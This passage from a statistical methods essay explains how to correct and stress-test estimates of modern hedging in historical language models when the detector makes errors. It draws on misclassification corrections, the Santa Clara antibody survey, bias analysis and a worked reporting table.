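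Chen and colleagues reach a different recommendation. They prove that the original prediction-powered method has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's formula in large samples, and that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels under their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under study. When Lee and colleagues drop that assumption, Rogan and Gladen's formula has the advantage.

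The choice depends mainly on where the labels come from. If historians have labelled a random sample of the model's answers, PPI++ or design-based supervised learning should be more precise. If the labels come from period passages and rewritten hedges, only Rogan and Gladen's formula makes sense, because the researcher decided how many of each to include. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that model the judge's error rates and methods that treat its output as a rough signal.

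### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A coronavirus survey from April 2020 is an example of estimating a low rate with a test whose specificity is uncertain. Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for sex, ethnicity and postcode, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected. That meant there were 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, which implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected. Earlier estimates from areas with outbreaks were 0.5% to 1%.

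Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the figures in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. In earlier trials, the test had been negative for 399 of 401 people without antibodies, a specificity of 99.5%. But two false positives in 401 people are also compatible with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which would be enough to produce all 50 positive results in the survey.

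If the specificity were exactly 99.5% and the sensitivity 80%, Rogan and Gladen's formula would give an infection rate of 1.3%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. Gelman and Carpenter instead used a Bayesian model, which estimates the infection rate and both error rates together from the data. It also keeps every rate between 0 and 1, so it can't produce a negative estimate. Without the adjustment for sex, ethnicity and postcode, its 95% interval for the infection rate was 0% to 1.8%.

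The survey team later added more trials of the test, for a total of 13 on specificity and 3 on sensitivity, and combined them as if the error rates were the same in every trial. Gelman and Carpenter say that the data contradict this. When they let the rates vary between trials, the interval widened to 0% to 16%, because three sensitivity trials were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity. They considered such a low sensitivity unrealistic, and when they assumed that the rates vary only moderately, the interval narrowed to 0.1% to 2.1%.

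Gelman and Carpenter say that the data are consistent with the original claim of a high infection rate, but also with almost nobody having been infected. Their reanalysis therefore removed the evidence for that claim without showing that it was false.

This problem would be harder for a hedging study with a less specific detector. Suppose the true contamination rate is 2% and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Distinguishing 2% from zero with Rogan and Gladen's formula would take about 10,000 answers from the model and 2,300 period passages. With the 1,000 answers and 200 passages used earlier, the interval would extend from below zero to more than 8%. Such data would not support a developer's claim that post-training had left "almost no" modern hedging.

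### Using error rates from another model, genre or decade

Labelling is expensive, so a researcher might want to measure a detector's errors on one historical model and use them to correct the rate for another. Whether this works depends partly on the method. Suppose a second model has a true contamination rate of 40%, and the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity as before, so it flags 38% of the answers. The researcher corrects this figure using results from the first model:

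| What the researcher reuses | Corrected rate for the second model |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% | 40% |
| Contaminated shares of 47% (flagged) and 2.4% (unflagged) | 19% |
| Average error of 7 points | 31% |

The second row is badly wrong because flagged answers are more likely to be contaminated when contamination is common. In the second model, 84% of flagged answers are contaminated, not 47%. The average error also changes with the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only Rogan and Gladen's formula stayed unbiased when the true rate changed.

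But the formula works here only because the sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. In the earlier example of a heavily contaminated model, the detector missed half of the 400 hedged answers and flagged 26% of all answers. Correcting that figure with a sensitivity of 80% gives 23%, but the true rate is 40%.

Differences in period balance cause the opposite error. The uncontaminated model that gave both sides in 60% of its answers had an apparent rate of 18%, which a borrowed specificity of 90% turns into a corrected rate of 11%. The one that gave both sides in only 10% of its answers had an apparent rate of 3%, and the same calculation gives −10%. The 11% looks believable, whereas the negative figure would at least alert the researcher that the specificity doesn't fit.

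Fiedler shows that correcting two models with the same error rates can make a real comparison less accurate than no correction. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw judgements put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Rogan and Gladen's formula with separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference of 4.8 points.

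Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J between them and its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a strong reason not to share error rates between the models. Sharing them can still mislead when the interval includes zero. This happened on the mathematics questions, where shared error rates turned a near tie into an apparent gap of 8.9 points.

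For hedging, error rates from one set of texts should be used on another only if three conditions hold:

- The detector is identical, including its instructions and, for a language model, its version.
- Clean answers of both kinds are equally likely to set it off. Weighting the false-alarm rates by genre helps only if the rate within each genre is the same.
- Trained hedging is equally easy to spot in both. This is doubtful if one model hedges in modern phrases and the other has learned only period vocabulary.

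A specificity measured on reviews from the 1880s may be wrong for newspapers of the 1920s, whose prose is closer to modern English. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a hedging detector's error rates carry over between genres or decades. Some evidence from medicine suggests that they may not, even for a laboratory test. In *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), a blog post that preceded his paper with Carpenter, Gelman attributes most of the extra width of his interval to the possibility that the test's error rates vary between laboratories.

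At low contamination rates, checking the specificity matters more than checking the sensitivity. In the 1,000-answer example, a one-point error in the borrowed specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.3 points, while a one-point error in the sensitivity moves it by only 0.14 points. However, a small check leaves a lot of uncertainty. If historians identify 50 clean answers from the new model and the detector leaves 45 unflagged, the result matches the borrowed 90%, but the margin of error is about 8 points. The true specificity could still differ from 90% by enough to shift a corrected rate of 10% by 10 points or more.

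## Testing how far the estimate depends on its assumptions

In the 1,000-answer example, the detector flags 17% of the answers, and Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects this to 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%. That interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that the detector raises more false alarms on the model's answers than on printed passages. If its specificity is 90% on the passages but only 85% on the answers, the true rate is about 3%. In that case, collecting more passages would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

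Epidemiologists have the same problem. Gustafson and McCandless (2010) say in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* that a typical analysis accounts for random sampling variation but ignores measurement error, which researchers often mention only as a caveat.

The omission can matter a lot. *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient* (Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff, 2010) reanalysed a Belgian dental survey in which examiners found tooth decay in 11.8% of 3,378 six-year-olds. The ordinary 95% interval extends about one percentage point either side of that figure. But agreement between examiners who saw the same children was low, with a kappa of only 0.577, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7.2% to 18.8%.

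The Santa Clara antibody survey is another example. The survey team's revised interval was 0.7% to 1.8%, while Gelman's first reanalysis, in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, gave 0.3% to 2.4%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) supports intervals like these only if the test's true false-positive rate was close to its measured value of about 0.5%.

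A sensitivity analysis repeats the correction under different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. (The name has nothing to do with the detector's sensitivity.)

### One error rate at a time

The simplest version changes one error rate and holds the other fixed. With an apparent rate of 17%, the formula gives:

| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
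| 85% | 80% | 3% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 100% | 8% |

Changing the specificity by 10 points moves the estimate by 13 points, but changing the sensitivity by 40 points moves it by only 6. Specificity has the larger effect because most answers are clean. For small changes, one extra point of specificity raises the corrected rate p by (1 − p)/J points, and one extra point of sensitivity lowers it by p/J points, where J is Youden's J.

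The ratio between the two effects is (1 − p)/p, where p is the true rate. It is 9 when the true rate is 10% and 1.5 when it is 40%. Above 50%, the sensitivity has the larger effect.

### The tipping point

If the specificity is 83%, the detector would flag 17% of the answers even if all of them were clean. The corrected rate is then zero, whatever the sensitivity.

The detector left 180 of 200 period passages unflagged, a specificity of 90% with a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%. If the true specificity is 83%, a different mix of genres is a more likely explanation than chance in that sample. In the earlier example with encyclopaedias and pamphlets, weighting the passages to match the model's style lowered the specificity by 8 points, and a fall of 7 would be enough here. A researcher would need to rule out such a fall before claiming that the model is contaminated at all.

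Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, call this approach target adjustment, because it works backwards from a chosen result. In 1959, a similar argument helped to settle a dispute over whether a genetic factor might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues showed that the factor's associations with smoking and lung cancer would have to be at least as strong as the association between the two. That was hard to believe, so the case that smoking causes lung cancer held up. A hedging detector, however, could plausibly have a specificity of 83%.

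Lash and colleagues object that the method only tests whether bias could explain the whole gap between the estimate and the target, so it doesn't give a plausible range. They also object that it is hard to interpret when there are several biases, and that knowing the tipping point can influence a researcher's view of what is plausible. Someone who knows that a specificity of 83% would overturn the result may find reasons to think 83% is too low. It would be safer to write down the plausible range for the specificity before calculating the tipping point.

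Calculating several tipping points is more informative than calculating one. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* did this for three possible sizes of a true effect. In the hedging example, with sensitivity at 80%, a specificity of about 86% gives a corrected rate of 5%, and a specificity of about 94% gives 15%.

### Both error rates at once

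Neither error rate is known exactly, so the next step is to vary them together:

| | Sensitivity 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 85% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Specificity 90% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| Specificity 95% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 14% |

The corrected rate now ranges from 3% to 22%. The combinations that produce these extremes may be among the more likely ones. A strict detector flags only blatant hedges, so it tends to have high specificity and low sensitivity, as in the 22% corner of the table. A lenient detector tends to have low specificity and high sensitivity, as in the 3% corner.

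Sometimes a researcher cannot give a range for each error rate, but can say that at most a certain share of all the labels are wrong. The economists Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, a working paper that preceded their 1995 article *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, show what follows from this alone. If that share is at most λ, then

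q − λ ≤ p ≤ q + λ

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The lower limit assumes that every wrong label is a false alarm, and the upper limit that every wrong label is a miss. In the 1,000-answer example, the detector mislabels 110 answers. A researcher who knew only that at most 11% of the labels were wrong could conclude that the true rate is between 6% and 28%. If up to 17% could be wrong, the lower limit would be zero.

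Horowitz and Manski also derive narrower limits, which here would be about 7% to 19%, for cases where mistakes are equally likely whatever the true label. The example doesn't meet that condition, because the detector misclassifies 20% of the contaminated answers and 10% of the clean ones.

They argue that when the data can only bound a quantity, estimating the bounds is more natural than estimating a single figure. That is a good rule for hedging studies too, though wide bounds may disappoint a developer who wants to show that one version of a model is better than another.

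Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, relates true and observed labels through a system of linear equations whose coefficients are the error probabilities. With two labels, the two equations are the earlier formula for the apparent rate and a matching formula for the share of unflagged answers.

A researcher can set limits on these coefficients and keep every value of p that satisfies the equations. Limiting the sensitivity to 60–90% and the specificity to 85–95% gives the range of 3% to 22% in the table. This range rests on different information about the detector than the range of 6% to 28% does, so it is not just a tighter version of it.

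Bounds are also possible when the only information is how well two readers agree. Kunz and colleagues show that if two readers have the same error rates and make independent mistakes, the true rate lies between

q / (q + (1 − q)/κ) and q / (q + κ(1 − q))

Suppose two historians each flag 17% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.55, about the same as in the 2025 study of anachronism. The true rate could then be from 10% to 27%. But this method works only if the historians don't make the same mistakes. If both wrongly reject the same encyclopaedia-style answers, kappa rises and the bounds narrow around the wrong rate. If they agree perfectly, the bounds shrink to exactly 17%, even if many of the shared labels are wrong.

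### Drawing the error rates at random

A grid gives every combination equal prominence, although a researcher may think a specificity of 90% much more likely than 81%. Probabilistic bias analysis takes this into account:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each error rate.
2. Draw one sensitivity and one specificity from those distributions.
3. Draw an apparent rate, to allow for chance in the 1,000 answers.
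4. Correct the apparent rate with Rogan and Gladen's formula.
5. Discard the result if it is impossible, such as a negative rate, and count the discards.
6. Repeat thousands of times, then report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the remaining results.

*Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that the observed data alone, here the answers under study, cannot supply the distributions in the first step, so researchers usually turn to validation studies. For hedging, the known-origin texts and the historians' labels would provide the validation data. Lash and colleagues also allow for expert opinion, but warn that experts tend to be overconfident and to favour the values they hope for.

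The next table shows the results for three invented distributions of the specificity. In every row, the sensitivity is most likely to be 80%, and the probability falls steadily to zero at 60% and 100%.

| Distribution of the specificity | Discarded | Median | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 90%, falling to zero at 80% and 100% | 5% | 10% | 1% to 21% |
| Every value from 80% to 100% equally likely | 15% | 12% | 1% to 23% |
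| Peak at 86%, falling to zero at 76% and 96% | 25% | 7% | 0.4% to 16% |

The range in the first row is far wider than the 7% to 13% we would get by treating the error rates as exactly 80% and 90%. Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the detector. Without the third step, which allows for chance in the 1,000 answers, the range would still run from 1% to 20%.

Lash and colleagues consider the flat distribution in the second row especially unrealistic. Under it, 79.9% is impossible but 80.1% is as likely as 90%. They know of only one published comparison of distribution shapes, in which shape made little difference when the centre and spread stayed the same. Here the flat distribution also has a wider spread, which probably explains most of the difference from the first row.

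In each discarded draw, the assumed specificity implies more false alarms than there are flags. Lash and colleagues say that discarding a small proportion of draws may do little harm, but that impossible results can also indicate poor assumptions or problems in the data. A researcher who had to discard a quarter of the draws, as in the third row, should find out why.

Discarding negative results also means that the range can never include zero, so the lower limit of 1% in the first row is not evidence that the model has any trained hedging. Reporting the range without the share of draws discarded hides the draws in which false alarms account for all the hedging detected.

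The example draws the two error rates independently, which ignores the trade-off between strict and lenient detectors and probably makes the range too narrow. In comparisons between models, a detector that is good at catching one model's hedges is also more likely to be good at catching the other's, so Lash and colleagues would link its sensitivities for the two models. For hedging, it is unclear how closely to link them, because Fiedler found that a judge's accuracy can differ greatly between models.

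Newer work analyzes several biases together. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* describes a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma that used 1,000 draws and repeated the procedure on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. Treating the biases together barely changed the result in that study, but the paper's simulation shows that the effect can be larger. The order of the corrections can also matter, and Lash and colleagues advise undoing biases in the reverse of the order in which they arose. A hedging study chooses its prompts before the detector labels the answers, so the researcher should correct the detector's errors first and then adjust for an unrepresentative set of prompts.

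Another check is to make the correction in a different way. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* ran its analysis once with sensitivity and specificity and again with predictive values, the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. For hedging, the equivalent is to compare the estimate from texts of known origin with the one from historians' labels on flagged and unflagged answers. Both estimates are 10% in the 1,000-answer example. If they differed by more than chance would explain, the known-origin texts might not resemble the model's answers, or the historians might be making mistakes.

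The same 170 flags give a median of 7%, 10% or 12% in the table's three rows, depending on the chosen distributions. This partly supports the objection that the output of probabilistic bias analysis only reflects those distributions.

Greenland (2004) replies that conventional and Bayesian intervals both start with "assume the following models and distributions" and follow from it by deduction. The uncorrected interval of 15% to 19%, for instance, describes the contamination rate only if the detector makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, similarly says that inference always requires assumptions as well as data.

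This is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but it doesn't show that any particular distribution is right. Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021) warn in *Bias Analysis Gone Bad* that people can misuse these methods, most often unintentionally. A developer who wanted a low contamination rate would be tempted to use the third row.

One answer is to check which conclusions hold under every distribution a reasonable critic might propose. *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model* takes a similar approach to medical evidence, using bounds instead of a single distribution. In the table, the claim that fewer than a quarter of the answers are contaminated holds under all three distributions, but the claim that at least 5% are contaminated holds under none of them.

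Critics can also do the analysis themselves. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* reassessed two findings about pesticides and cancer using only published results. A reader with the counts behind a contamination rate could likewise reassess it using different error rates.

Bias analysis can affect practical decisions. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had found a weak link between electromagnetic fields in homes and childhood leukaemia. Together they put the risk at 1.3 to 2.3 times normal, and some groups wanted power lines moved. According to Lash and colleagues, a probabilistic bias analysis then found that more plausible intervals could easily include no effect, as well as effects too large to fit the surveillance data. This weakened the case for acting on those studies, though it did not show that the fields were harmless.

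### Changing the definitions

The analyses so far keep the definition of "contaminated" fixed and vary the detector's errors. Changing the definition changes what the rate measures, so rates can differ even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, the three voting rules described earlier gave rates of 20%, 35% and 60% for the same 100 answers.

The same can happen with a model whose corrected rate is 10%. Suppose three historians read 85 flagged and 83 unflagged answers from the 1,000. By majority vote, 40 of the flagged answers and 2 of the unflagged ones are contaminated, which gives the 10% rate. If the vote must be unanimous, the counts fall to 25 and 0, and the rate to 5%. If one vote is enough, the counts rise to 60 and 9, and the rate to 21%.

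Undecidable answers can matter as much. Suppose the 10% estimate was calculated by counting 14 undecidable answers as clean, 10 of them flagged and 4 unflagged. Dropping them gives 11%, and counting them as contaminated gives 16%. The 4 unflagged answers account for most of that 6-point rise because each represents ten answers, while each flagged one represents only two.

The choice of prompts may make a bigger difference. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions concern subjects that are still controversial, and the other 500 concern disputes that have died out. The detector flags 120 answers in the first group and 50 in the second. Correcting both counts with the same error rates gives contamination rates of 20% and 0%. The overall estimate of 10% therefore depends on the even split between the groups. If 80% of the questions concerned current controversies, the estimate would be 16%.

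The genre mix affects the estimate because it changes the specificity. Suppose half of the 200 period passages come from encyclopaedias and half from essays, and the detector flags 16% of the encyclopaedia passages and 4% of the essay passages. If three quarters of the model's clean answers resemble encyclopaedia entries, the specificity is 87% and the corrected rate is 6%. If only a quarter do, the specificity is 93% and the corrected rate is 14%.

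The researcher also has to decide whether to count surplus balance learned from period reference books. The contamination rate excludes it, but a historian measuring how far the model departs from its period may want to include it. If a version trained only on period manuals showed that the manuals had added 8 points of balance, including them would bring the total to 18%.

Choices about the detector can change a study's conclusions as well as its rates. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 language models and various prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models about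 half the time.

People made these errors while following ordinary practice. By deliberately choosing among the models and prompts to get a particular result, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Where there was a real difference, they could reverse its direction in 68.3% of cases.

Careful prompting did not remove the risk. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation the analysis could explain, compared with 21% for the nature of the task. This fits Kocur's experience with prejudice in Polish passages, where changing the judge mattered far more than revising the instructions. Good agreement among human labellers didn't predict a lower risk either, so a detector may still lead to the wrong conclusion even when a panel of historians agree with each other.

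With just 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers added uncorrected machine labels. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also controlled false positives, but they increased the false-negative rate by up to 60 percentage points.

Baumann and colleagues studied whether differences were statistically significant, not how large a rate was, and none of the tasks they describe involved hedging in historical models. The 31% therefore should not be applied to contamination estimates. But it is easy to follow their main recommendations, which are to choose the model and prompt before seeing the results and to report every combination tried.

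### A reporting table

Lash and colleagues advise researchers to report every bias analysis they completed, not only the interesting ones, and to restate the assumptions alongside the results. *First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention against assisting others* separates random error from uncertainty about the error rates, which shows where better data would help most. Random error contributed more to the width of the interval in that study.

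The table below applies this advice to a fictional historical model with a 1913 cutoff, using the figures from this section. The main estimate uses majority votes, counts undecidable answers as clean and excludes surplus period balance.

| Analysis | Assumptions | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate | No correction; 170 of 1,000 answers flagged | 17% (15% to 19%) |
| Main estimate | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%, from 300 texts of known origin | 10% (4% to 16%) |
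| Vary specificity | 85% to 95% | 3% to 16% |
| Vary sensitivity | 60% to 100% | 8% to 14% |
| Vary both | Specificity 85% to 95%, sensitivity 60% to 90% | 3% to 22% |
| Tipping point | Specificity 83% | 0% |
| Worst case | At most 11% of labels wrong | 6% to 28% |
| Random error only | Sensitivity and specificity exactly right | 7% to 13% |
| Doubt about error rates only | Specificity peaks at 90%; 5% of draws discarded | 1% to 20% |
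| Both sources of error | Same distributions; 5% of draws discarded | 1% to 21% |
| Lower specificity | Specificity peaks at 86%; 25% of draws discarded | 0.4% to 16% |
| Voting rule | Unanimous; majority; one vote | 5%; 10%; 21% |
| Undecidable answers | Clean; dropped; contaminated | 10%; 11%; 16% |
| Prompts | Dead disputes; all; current controversies | 0%; 10%; 20% |
| Share of encyclopaedia-style answers | A quarter; half; three quarters | 14%; 10%; 6% |
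| Surplus period balance | Excluded; included | 10%; 18% |

On these results, trained hedging probably affects fewer than three answers in ten. It may affect none, because if the detector's specificity is 83%, false positives would account for every flag. Testing more answers would barely narrow the range, so the money would be better spent on measuring how often the detector flags clean answers in the genres the model imitates.
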